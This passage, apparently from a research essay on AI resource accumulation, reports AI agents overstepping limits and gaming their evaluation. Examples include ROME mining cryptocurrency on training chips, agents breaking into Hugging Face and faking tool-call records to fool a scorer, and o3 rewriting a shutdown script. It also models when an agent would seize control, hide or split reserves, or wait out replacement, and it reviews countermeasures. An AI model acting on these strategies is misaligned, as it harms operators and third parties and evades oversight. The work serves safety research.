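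These thresholds are hard to reconcile with another of Saklakov's claims, that misaligned agents have a positive incentive to seize control for almost all reward functions. In his own table of examples, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, a 1 per cent shutdown risk and a cost of 50 does better by obeying. He bases the broader claim on the work of Turner and colleagues, but their best-known result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about average reward over an unlimited future. One-off costs don't matter to such agents. Their definition of "most" reward functions is also much weaker than "almost all".

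The claim is closest to true for extremely patient agents with endless goals. As the discount factor approaches 1, the value of seizing control grows without limit, while the value of obeying can't exceed $r/q$, or 100 periods of reward at a 1 per cent risk. An agent with a task it can finish has less to gain. At the same risk, if the proof-searching system needs ten more periods, it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing before it is shut down. Seizing control could raise that chance by at most ten percentage points, even if the attempt were certain to succeed and took no time.

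Saklakov assumes that seizing control always succeeds. The result changes considerably if an attempt can fail and leave the agent with nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent shutdown risk, a free attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 51 per cent, because obeying gives the agent roughly 51 per cent of the 99 it would get from success.

The model also gives the agent no way to reduce the risk of shutdown other than seizing control, although being useful and predictable may well reduce it. If good behaviour lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, obeying would be worth about 91 periods of reward. The agent would then seize control only if success were certain and doing so used up less than eight periods of reward.

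### When waiting improves the odds

Saklakov's agent either seizes control immediately or never does, because nothing in the model improves with time. If seizing control is already worthwhile, each period of delay risks a shutdown first, and if it isn't, waiting won't make it worthwhile. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting could raise the chance of success or lower the cost.

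A reserve of compute might do that. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of seizing control if it tries today, and would have a 30 per cent chance if it first spent another period gathering resources. Obedience, failure and replacement are all worth zero to it. If $q$ is now the chance that developers replace it before the next period, waiting gives it an overall chance of $0.3(1-q)$. Ignoring discounting, it should wait unless $q$ is above two-thirds.

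Smaller improvements justify much less waiting. If waiting another period would raise the chance of success only from 10 to 11 per cent, the agent should wait only if its chance of being replaced in that time is below about 9 per cent. An agent that has already gathered most of the resources it can use is therefore more sensitive to a deadline than one that is still gathering them quickly.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the assumption that obedience is worth nothing to the agent. If doing its assigned work until it was replaced were worth a fifth as much to the agent as control, it would keep working rather than take a 10 per cent chance of control, even if it were certain to be replaced next period.

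If an agent places no value on obedience, replacing it more often can make a successful seizure slightly less likely but failed attempts much more common. At a 60 per cent chance of replacement, the agent waits, survives to make an attempt 40 per cent of the time, and succeeds 12 per cent of the time overall. At 70 per cent, it always makes an attempt immediately and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Failed attempts could do damage, but they would also reveal the problem while the agent was still weak.

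### Agents that expect replacement

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in more detail when an AI system would have reason to wait. He considers systems that behave well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. His subjective estimate was a chance of about 25 per cent that common training methods would produce scheming in a system that was goal-directed, understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than humans. Scheming is worthwhile for the system only if it, or something that shares its goals, lasts long enough to benefit.

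Carlsmith illustrates this with three successive models, GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8 (all hypothetical when he was writing). GPT-6 has the goal of producing a certain data structure and can't escape its developers' control, but GPT-8, two years later, will be able to. Even if GPT-6 preserves its goal throughout its own training by behaving well, GPT-8's escape won't advance that goal unless GPT-8 shares it. GPT-6 might bring this about by influencing the training of GPT-7, which would then have to do the same for GPT-8, all under continued monitoring. Or similar training methods might happen to give all three models similar goals.

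Replacement is not a total loss to the agent if its successor might share its goal. Take the example in which the agent has a 10 per cent chance of seizing control today and a 30 per cent chance if it waits, and suppose a successor would have the same 30 per cent chance. If the agent thinks the successor is more than one-third likely to share its goal, it should wait even if it is certain to be replaced, because the successor offers better odds than acting today. Training each model towards noticeably different goals would weaken this reason to wait. A model that places little value on obedience would then have more reason to act before it is replaced, unless its developers could offer it a deal.

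The system must also care about the period when the opportunity arises. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year. Such a model has no reason to prepare for the escape. But rapid AI progress could bring the opportunity within six months, and then the same goal could give the model a reason to wait.

The choice also depends on what the agent could achieve immediately. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model could make about a dozen paperclips before its developers noticed and modified it, or behave well for a small chance of eventually making 10⁷⁰. A model that values every paperclip equally would wait even if its chance of success were tiny. A model that mainly wants at least one paperclip would probably make one now, since backup copies and further checks would add very little. If it could not make even one during training,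 waiting could be its best choice despite its modest goal.

Developers may also announce a replacement date in advance. A constant loss rate then describes the risk poorly, because the risk is close to zero until that date and 100 per cent when it arrives. Suppose an agent has 300 computing hours left, will be replaced on Friday evening, and needs a day to use them. If it will learn on Wednesday which proof method works, it should hold the hours until then. If it won't learn until Saturday, it should pick a method and start by Thursday evening. An experimenter could vary the announced date and check whether the agent changes when it uses its hours. An agent that expects its successor to continue the same search could leave the hours unused.

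### Reserves that attract attention

So far the loss rate has not depended on how much the agent holds. In practice, operators are more likely to notice a large stockpile, and have more reason to take it back. Suppose the loss rate for a reserve of $R$ units is $R/1000$, so that a reserve of 100 units has a 10 per cent chance of being lost and one of 500 units has a 50 per cent chance. The amount the agent can expect to keep is

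$$R\left(1-\frac{R}{1000}\right).$$

The agent keeps the most on average, 250 units, when it has 500. With 600, it would keep only 240 on average, so the extra hundred would leave it worse off even if it gave up nothing to get them.

Dividing the reserve into small lots could make a much larger total worthwhile. If the agent keeps five separate lots of 100 units, and the chance that operators notice each lot depends only on that lot's size, each has a 10 per cent loss rate and the agent keeps 450 units on average. This works only if the lots are hard to connect, because an administrator who found one unauthorised account would probably search for others and could find all five together.

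Splitting a reserve across machines can help an agent even if it doesn't make the reserve harder to notice. If each of three machines has an independent 30 per cent chance of being lost, the agent expects to keep 70 per cent of its compute, just as it would with everything on one machine at the same risk. But its chance of losing everything falls from 30 per cent to 2.7 per cent. This matters to an agent that could restart its work from a single machine. Omohundro saw the same advantage in keeping copies in different places.

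Hiding a reserve can likewise make a longer wait worthwhile. In the two-project example, the agent that is 90 per cent sure should commit its compute if the loss rate is 20 per cent. If it could reduce the rate to 5 per cent by hiding the compute, holding would be worth about 94, which is about 4 more than committing. It would have no reason to hide the compute if the drawbacks, such as slower work or the risk of a harsher response if its operators found out, outweighed that gain.

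An agent could also lower the risk by being open about its reserve. A laboratory that allows unused hours to carry over from week to week has little reason to confiscate them. With that permission, the agent would have more reason to save hours and less reason to hide them, and the laboratory would know how many it held.

### When humans act first

Operators who expect an AI to seize control have a reason to shut it down before it can. Saklakov models this as a game in which humans choose between trusting the AI and pre-empting it, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If seizing control is worth at least as much to the AI as obeying, trust is unstable because humans know the AI has no reason to refrain. If seizing control is worth less, humans and the AI can keep cooperating as long as each expects the other to.

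Saklakov concludes that the first case ends in open conflict, but this doesn't follow from his payoffs. The AI gets zero if humans shut it down while it cooperates, and a "low" payoff if it fights humans who are already moving against it. It would fight only if that low payoff is above zero. If resistance is likely to fail and the fight itself leaves the AI worse off, the AI has no reason to resist, and humans who pre-empt it shut it down without a conflict.

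The value of obeying also depends on what the AI expects humans to do. Saklakov notes that an expected attack in effect raises the shutdown risk, although he keeps the risk fixed in his analysis. In his example with a cost of 50 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per period, obeying is worth 50.25 periods of reward and seizing control is worth 49, so the agent obeys. If operators raise the risk to 2 per cent because they fear the agent will seize control, obeying is worth only about 34, which gives the agent a reason to seize control.

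This happens because the higher risk applies to an obedient agent. A threat to shut the agent down only if it breaks a rule instead lowers the value of breaking the rule without changing the value of obeying. In the same example, operators who had raised the risk to 2 per cent could restore the incentive to obey by stopping about 16 per cent of attempts to seize control, or by returning the risk to 1 per cent. Either remedy requires the agent to believe that obedience makes it safer, and false alarms would weaken that belief.

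Humans may still have a reason to act early if the AI is becoming more powerful. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model from international relations to AI systems with roughly human-level power. War destroys resources, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing on how to divide them. Goldstein argues that an AI that is gaining power would struggle to make such an agreement credible, because it could demand better terms once it was stronger.

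Suppose humans and an AI are competing for resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning today, humans can expect a net 60 from fighting and the AI can expect 20. Any division that gives the AI between 20 and 40 would be at least as good for both as fighting. But if the AI's chance of winning will soon rise to 60 per cent, it will later be able to expect 50 from fighting, so it won't accept less. Humans would then get at most 50 from a peaceful division, which is less than the 60 they can expect by fighting now.

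If an AI's odds will improve from 10 to 30 per cent, it has a reason to wait and humans have a reason to act first. If the AI realises this, it must add the chance of human pre-emption to its loss rate, which makes waiting less attractive. A visible reserve of compute could give the operators a reason to act first even if the AI were saving it for a harmless purpose, because they might not be able to tell what it was for.

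Hiding the reserve would make an immediate response less likely but could lead to conflict in another way. Goldstein also expects conflict when the two sides disagree about who would win, and he thinks AI capabilities are especially hard to measure. Operators who didn't know about the reserve could underestimate the AI and reject terms they would otherwise have accepted. They could also wrongly suspect a reserve and shut down an AI that posed no threat.

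Saklakov's game leaves out the measures that operators would probably try before a complete shutdown. For example, they could reclaim unused hours every night while leaving the agent running. The loss rate for saved hours would then be 100 per cent, but the agent's risk of shutdown would be no higher, so obeying would keep most of its value. The agent would still have a reason to turn spare hours into something its operators couldn't reclaim, such as money in an outside account.

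## What AI systems have done in tests and in use

During its training, an AI agent called ROME used some of its developers' chips to mine cryptocurrency, and it appears to have come close to turning spare computing hours into money in an outside account. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Whether an agent in such a case was accumulating resources depends on whether it needed them for its task, whether it had permission to take them, and whether it kept any for later. Most of the published evidence concerns permission, much less concerns need, and hardly any concerns what the agents kept.

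### Ability and inclination

An AI system that can acquire computing power when told to has the ability, but it shows an inclination only if it does so without being told. A test of ability can't replace a test of inclination because a system may be able to do something it isn't inclined to do, just as most locksmiths could burgle a house but very few do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' ability to self-replicate, or copy themselves to other machines. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on these tests rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. AISI's RepliBench benchmark covers the separate skills that self-replication would take. In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models were best at the early stages, obtaining compute and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto that compute and stay there.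 AISI found these skills improving only in controlled, simplified environments.

A system that can rent a server but will probably lose it soon afterwards has little reason to keep a reserve of machines.

AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and newer ones are probably more capable. At the time, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

*SysAdmin* (2026) directly measures the inclination of leading AI models to seek power, including through resource acquisition, self-preservation, concealment and attempts to gain autonomy. Another AI model judged the results and flagged power-seeking in 1.82 per cent of runs across all models and four experimental conditions. If ordinary use resembled the test, a company that ran such agents a thousand times a day would see about 18 flagged runs.

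The researchers also checked that the judge could recognise power-seeking. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra system privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned task and continue despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. People who reviewed a set of its judgments agreed with 40 reports of power-seeking but considered 11 others harmless. They found no case that the judge had missed, so the true rate of power-seeking is probably below 1.82 per cent.

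The source of the instruction also matters in interpreting the 40 runs, because Gemini 2.5 Pro sought privileges in them at the researchers' request. An agent that criminals build to steal computing power provides the same kind of evidence. It demonstrates ability and may be dangerous, but it seeks more resources because the criminals want them.

### Breaking a rule to finish a task

A rate that is close to zero under normal conditions may rise when an agent is failing at its task. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 5,874 tasks. Each task gives a model two tools and tells it that both will achieve the same result. One tool is safe. The instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. The tools only simulate dangerous actions, so a model can choose the forbidden one even if it lacks the skill to carry out the real action unaided.

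Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, and the researchers tell the model that the fault lies in another part of the system. They then send up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Depending on the task, these might warn that a deadline is close, that the model may soon be replaced, or that it has less than 1 per cent of its processing power left. The model has up to 12 turns at each of 13 levels of pressure, starting with none. If it stops trying at any level, the next message arrives. The run ends in failure the first time the model uses the forbidden tool.

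With no pressure, OpenAI's o3 used a forbidden tool in about 2.2 per cent of scenarios, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B did so in about 57.8 per cent. In full runs, where pressure rose to the highest level, the models used it in 46.9 per cent of scenarios on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79 per cent.

Part of this increase may come from repetition. A model that faces 13 levels has more chances to use the forbidden tool than a model that faces one. Even if the pressure had no effect, a model with a constant 5 per cent chance of using the tool at each level would use it in about 49 per cent of full runs. Sehwag and colleagues report that many failures happen as soon as the pressure begins, which suggests that the messages matter too. A control group that received 12 neutral reminders would separate the two effects.

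The name of the forbidden tool also made a large difference. In one case, the researchers changed the name from a phrase about forcing a privilege escalation to one about enabling direct access to logs, but left the tool's function and the warnings about it unchanged. Across the benchmark, harmless-sounding names raised the failure rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. This matters for resource acquisition because resources are rarely labelled in a way that shows taking them would be theft, and another team's login usually looks like any other.

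When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tools were unsafe, the models answered yes more than 99 per cent of the time on average, so their answers would not have predicted these results.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability had little to do with how often it broke the rules. This may not count against Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that better training methods will produce more power-seeking agents, because the forbidden tool needs no input and is extremely easy to use. In the laboratory example, a more capable agent might find a way into the other team's machines that a weaker one would miss, but PropensityBench is designed to remove that advantage.

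Only 35 of the 979 underlying scenarios concern acquiring and managing resources, so the averages mostly reflect other kinds of misconduct, such as cyberattacks and work on dangerous chemicals. The design also settles two of the three questions in advance. The model needs the forbidden tool because the other one never works, and it doesn't have permission to use it. The third question, whether the model would keep anything for later, can't be answered because the run ends as soon as it uses the tool. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that many models will break a rule to finish a task, but it doesn't test whether they would take more than the task requires.

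### What a prompt can change

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's behaviour as much as pressure does. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several experiments that illustrate this. The experiments concern shutdown and replacement, which are closely related to resource acquisition in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments.

In one experiment, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced. In about 5 per cent of tests, the model tried to disable the system monitoring it, compared with less than 1 per cent without the strong wording. In another experiment, Palisade Research had o3 solve a series of maths problems and warned it that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The model rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow itself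 to be shut down, it did so in 7 of 100 runs.

The size of that fall suggests that o3 had mostly treated the script as an obstacle to reaching the next problem. A model trying to keep itself running would have had the same reason to interfere in both versions. Clear instructions don't work on every model, however. Chin reports that Grok 4 interfered in about 90 per cent of runs even after Palisade told it to put allowing the shutdown above everything else.

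Tests whose prompts stress a goal are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, and some critics dismiss them as rigged. But they come closer to the conditions in the formal arguments, where an agent has one goal and nothing else competes with it. If a model seeks power only when a prompt tells it to put its goal above everything, this supports Bostrom's thesis, which requires only that power be useful for many goals. It also suggests that the model doesn't normally pursue any goal that way, which matters for predicting how deployed systems will behave.

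The prompts in *SysAdmin*'s 40 control runs asked the model directly to seek power. These runs therefore test only whether it will follow that instruction, not whether it will seek resources as a means when a prompt stresses an unrelated goal, such as proving a theorem.

A low rate can also be misleading if models behave better when they think they are in a test. In an Anthropic experiment that Chin describes, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. Incidents outside planned tests of resource acquisition are therefore particularly useful evidence, even though investigators can't control the conditions.

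### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is a language-model agent that writes and runs code. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' technical report, describes how a cloud firewall alerted them to suspicious traffic from their training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the alerts returned intermittently over several runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious outbound traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the developers found in the logs that ROME had started the steps that led to it.

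The developers report that the agent diverted graphics chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. It also opened a connection to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's controls on incoming traffic. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed to complete the agent's tasks.

If this account is right, ROME is the clearest case here of an agent using computing power without permission for something its work did not require. But the chips already belonged to the training project, so ROME misused an existing allocation. The new resource would have been any coins it mined.

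The logs are good evidence that the traffic came from ROME's actions, but much weaker evidence of why it acted. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning. But coins are useful to an agent only if it can spend them later, perhaps on more chips, and the developers mention no purchase or plan to make one in their account of the incident. It is also unclear why training would have encouraged mining, which used up computing capacity and did nothing to complete the tasks.

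Contaminated code could explain the logs equally well. ROME's developers built many of its training tasks from public code repositories, which sometimes contain malicious files or depend on compromised packages. If the agent installed one of these packages while fixing a bug, its own tool call would have started the mining without the agent deciding to mine anything. Malicious software also often opens outside connections. The developers knew about this general danger, since they later planted malicious files and vulnerable dependencies in repositories to create safety-training examples.

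ROME may also have been imitating people. Its developers collected examples of terminal use from online forums, and a model trained on such material could occasionally reproduce commands unrelated to its task. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely, because a model tries many different actions before training favours the successful ones. A third possibility is that someone with access to the system used the agent to do the mining, although the developers report no evidence of this.

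The commands would help to choose between these explanations. The instrumental explanation would fit well if the agent wrote its own mining configuration, sent the proceeds to an account it controlled and then checked the balance, but not if the miner arrived inside a package and paid a stranger. The developers' description of the incident omits the commands, the destination of any proceeds and the amount of computing time involved. Until such details are public, the ROME incident is reasonable evidence that an agent in training can misuse compute, but weak evidence that the agent wanted the money.

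### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is much better documented. It began with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to customers, also took part.

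The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. From 8 July, some of them got online by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They found login details that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed publicly. They used these details, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of its data-processing workers, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and download four private code repositories.

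The agents also acquired resources elsewhere. From 9 to 13 July, they used someone's account at another company to store attack software and credentials. One agent took over a container (a self-contained computing environment) that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal.

The container is the closest thing in this list to extra computing power, but the agents seem to have used it mainly to connect to other systems. According to OpenAI, they used it to forward requests, return results, share data with other agents and reach Hugging Face. The incident is therefore better evidence of agents seeking access than of agents accumulating compute.

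The AI safety group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the agents' reasons. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible. In ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove that it has broken into a program through a particular flaw. In some tasks, the flaw can't be exploited, which the test's designers had not intended. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how the flags were generated and could produce one for any task. But they believed the scoring system would read a record of their actions and reject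 a flag obtained in the wrong way.

The agents therefore looked for a general method of fooling the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find details in other runs of the test. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that they were looking for answers that would let them pass. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on the test. METR's account of their specific motive is better supported, because its investigators could read the agents' private reasoning, and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

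A model's written reasoning does not always accurately explain why it acts, but these agents had little apparent reason to disguise theirs. METR found that they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in changing their written reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer would not read.

Hundreds of agents broke into a company because they thought they needed inside knowledge of the scorer. METR believes that OpenAI had never implemented the check they expected, so the scorer would have accepted the flags they already had. If that is right, the break-in was unnecessary. An agent that overestimates the difficulty of its task can take far more than it needs while believing that it is taking just enough.

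The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks. They joined because they expected the research to be useful to everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

The formal models do not include this willingness to help as a motive. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. A model of a single agent protecting its own resources would not predict this unless the agents also cared about the group's success.

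Training may have contributed more directly. OpenAI reports that a message board and unauthorised internet access were already available while the research agents were being trained. In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. If training rewarded agents that succeeded in this way, later agents may have learned to look for outside access whether or not a task required it. Giving the same model only solvable tasks, in a secure copy of the environment, would help show whether it looks for outside access out of habit or in response to failure.

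METR's investigation had practical limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not run new experiments on the research model. At least 96 transcripts were also unreliable because they contained tool calls that the agents had faked. The investigators thought the faked calls they found were small tests, but could not rule out others that were better hidden.

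### Did any agent keep a reserve?

The agents at OpenAI stored logins and key material. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face logins, confirmed that they worked and posted them on the message board, where agents in later runs could use them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. They used it to create new administrator credentials and regain control of the service.

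The second event comes closest to drawing on a reserve, because one group of agents benefited from keys that another had stored. But the keys may have been left over from earlier work. The earlier agents had a definite purpose, to beat the test, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish that they kept the keys for uses not yet decided.

An agent may have to store very little. With the key material, for example, the agents could make new credentials whenever they needed them, so they didn't need to keep a program running on the machine they wanted to control.

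The agents reasoned most explicitly about keeping options open when they discussed clean records, which are not a resource in the usual sense. They called an agent "poisoned" once the flag had appeared in its record, because they thought the scorer would then reject anything it submitted. An agent could never undo this, so a clean record was valuable. In one exchange METR quotes, an agent with a clean record asked whether a new method of faking tool results could produce a convincing flag. The agents that had developed the method told it not to try this yet and to test the method first on a harmless piece of text, because its clean record was worth more.

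Arrow and Fisher's landowner has the same reason to put off an irreversible step. The agents used up other things as the theory would predict. When they needed volunteers for risky experiments, their recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and pressured poisoned ones by pointing out that they had no score to lose. Neither group had much to gain by holding back. The agents could therefore weigh the value of waiting, but they did so for a purpose they had already chosen.

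None of these cases shows an AI system holding computing power, money or access for uses it had not yet decided on. ROME might have accumulated coins, but its developers do not report a balance. The evidence for excess acquisition is much stronger. Models in PropensityBench and agents at OpenAI broke explicit or well-understood limits, usually because they thought they could not succeed otherwise. The evidence that agents take more than they believe they need comes mostly from ROME, whose reasons are unclear.

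These cases give only modest support to the claim that resources are useful for most goals, since they involve a narrow range of goals. METR thinks that by pooling their work, the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Yet by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and their interest in Hugging Face had fallen sharply, partly because many of their runs had ended and partly because of the lack of useful results. Agents that valued access for its own sake would have had less reason to lose interest.

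Investigators haven't proven that any agent kept a reserve, but this is only weak evidence that agents don't keep them, because OpenAI was investigating how the agents had got in and how to remove them, and METR was investigating why they had acted. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Separate agents may each have made an account for immediate use, or some may have made spares in case the company closed the others. The login history of those accounts and the agents' reasoning when creating them could show which.

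## Designing AI systems that gain less from reserves

An agent has reason to build a reserve, such as a spare account, only if the reserve might be worth something to it. That value depends on how much more the agent could do with the reserve, how much it values doing more, how far ahead it cares about results, and what it would lose if its operators shut it down before it used the reserve. Researchers have proposed designs that change each of these factors. Some of these designs discourage an agent from taking resources but give it more reason to save the ones it has.

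### A penalty on gaining power

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

- $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
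- $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent uses only to calculate the penalty.
- $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then did its best for that goal.
- $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step.
- $\lambda$ sets the severity of the penalty.

Suppose the other team's machines would raise the proof-searching system's chance of success by 0.1, and its chances at three unrelated tasks by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. With $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty is 0.2, which is more than the gain, so the system leaves the machines alone. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the penalty is only 0.05 and the system takes them. Permission doesn't affect the calculation, so a request that the other team was certain to grant would carry the same penalty as a break-in.

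Turner generates the auxiliary goals at random. An action that changes the agent's ability to achieve many random goals probably also changes its ability to achieve the goal its designers should have given it. In one of his tests, five random goals were enough.

An agent penalised for differences from the world's starting state has a reason to stop changes that would have happened anyway. An agent penalised for differences from a world in which it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. Turner therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that step. He penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from gaining ability by avoiding shutdown.

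If the system's 1,000 hours carry over from week to week, using them reduces what it could do for every auxiliary goal, while doing nothing keeps them available. Because AUP penalises such losses, it discourages the system from spending its own allowance as well as from taking another team's machines.

Turner tested the method in five gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves from cell to cell. In each, the agent could cause a side effect, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner or disabling an off-switch. With 30 random auxiliary goals and a perfect model for looking ahead, the AUP agent achieved the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary agent did so in two.

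A version without the model failed the off-switch test. For example, an auxiliary goal might give a reward of 1 for every step the agent keeps running, with a discount factor of 0.996. This goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing now and disables the switch at the next step, so the penalty counts a difference of only 1. The same problem could arise with computing power. If the agent could take some machines now or a minute later, comparing those two options would make taking them now look almost harmless.

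*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for building or removing patterns of cells, and damage to green cells counted as a side effect. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration.

| Task | Side effects relative to an agent without the penalty | Reward relative to that agent |
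|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

These results show that the penalty need not make an agent less useful, although the researchers evaluated each agent in the environments it had trained in. A severe penalty can still stop an agent from working, as in SafeLife, where the agent stopped moving when $\lambda$ was high enough. Turner suggests starting with a severe penalty and reducing it until the agent becomes effective. But for a task that needs a lot of computing power, a penalty mild enough to allow the work might also let the agent acquire more than it needs.

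Neither set of experiments used a language model or gave the agent a stock of resources to accumulate. To apply AUP to a coding agent, developers would have to estimate how much each command changes the agent's ability to do unrelated tasks, and decide what counts as doing nothing while other programs run. Turner says he does not present a method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

### Goals that an agent can fully meet

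Developers could instead limit how much an agent values extra results. In the two-project example, suppose the agent can split its compute between the projects and earns a return in proportion to the compute it puts into the right one. If a return of 50 fully satisfies it, it can put half into each project and be certain of getting 50 today. Waiting would let it earn 100, but the extra 50 is worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to keep compute in reserve.

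An agent can seldom be certain of meeting its target, so one that maximises its chance of producing a single proof still gains from spare capacity, though each extra unit helps less. Turner makes this point about Minsky's imagined proof-seeking machine, which would be less likely to succeed if it let people use resources for anything else.

Giving the agent a target probability of success would remove this incentive. In the earlier example, where each unit of compute halves the chance of failure, an agent that needs only a 95 per cent chance of a proof can stop at five units, which give it about 97 per cent. It has no reason to take a sixth unit, even a free one, but no reason to refuse it either, so the designers would have to add a small preference for using less compute.

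The agent also has to estimate its chance of passing accurately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably underestimated theirs, so a rule to stop at a 95 per cent chance would not have stopped them.

### Risk aversion over resources

A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. The agent that halves its chance of failure with each unit already behaves this way. It would choose three guaranteed units, which give it a 0.875 chance of a proof, over an even chance of six or none, which gives it a chance of about 0.49.

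Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, try to give language models this attitude to resources in general. They hope that a misaligned but risk-averse agent would make a deal with humans instead of rebelling. Suppose an agent values $x$ computing credits at

$$u(x)=1-2^{-x/10},$$

so each 10 credits halves the distance to full satisfaction. If rebelling gave it a 30 per cent chance of 100 credits and otherwise nothing, it would prefer a certain offer of just over 5 credits. An agent indifferent to risk would hold out for 30.

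This formula has constant absolute risk aversion, so the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has. A growing reserve would therefore not make it bolder. Dhoot and colleagues describe this kind of risk aversion in a constitution, a document describing the character they want a model to have. They then train models to match it with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from guidance on its own outputs. The resulting models were competitive with models trained directly on the benchmark's format, and generalised better to unfamiliar cases for two of the four models tested. These results are encouraging, but a model that chooses the safe option in a benchmark may not turn down extra computing power in the middle of a difficult task.

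Risk aversion can weaken one reason for holding a reserve while strengthening another. In the two-project example, suppose the agent's return comes in credits, which it values by this formula. Splitting its compute guarantees 50 credits, which already bring it close to full satisfaction, so it should wait for the answer only if the loss rate is below about 2 per cent. For an agent indifferent to risk, the threshold is 49.5 per cent.

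But an uncertain income gives the same agent a reason to save. Suppose it has 100 credits this week, values each week's spending by the formula, and expects another 50 next week. It should save 25 so that it can spend 75 each week. If next week's allowance could instead be 0 or 100 with equal probability, it should save about 45. The average allowance is the same, but running out would hurt the agent much more than extra credits would help it. A laboratory could therefore get a risk-averse agent to save less by making the agent's allowance more predictable.

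### Short horizons

An agent that doesn't care about next week's results has no reason to save compute for them. Even the undecided agent in the two-project example should commit its compute immediately if its discount factor is 0.5 or less per period.

One formal argument that AI agents would resist shutdown also depends on patience. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that can either shut down or go to a state it can keep revisiting. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the rewards of these two outcomes turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing. Suppose reaching the other state takes three steps longer than shutting down, and the agent then collects that state's reward at every step. The swap is then guaranteed to have this effect only if the discount factor is above about 0.68.

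Impatience makes an agent much less useful for long tasks. At a discount factor of 0.5 per day, a result worth 100 in ten days is worth less than 0.1 today, so the agent would prefer a result worth 1 tomorrow.

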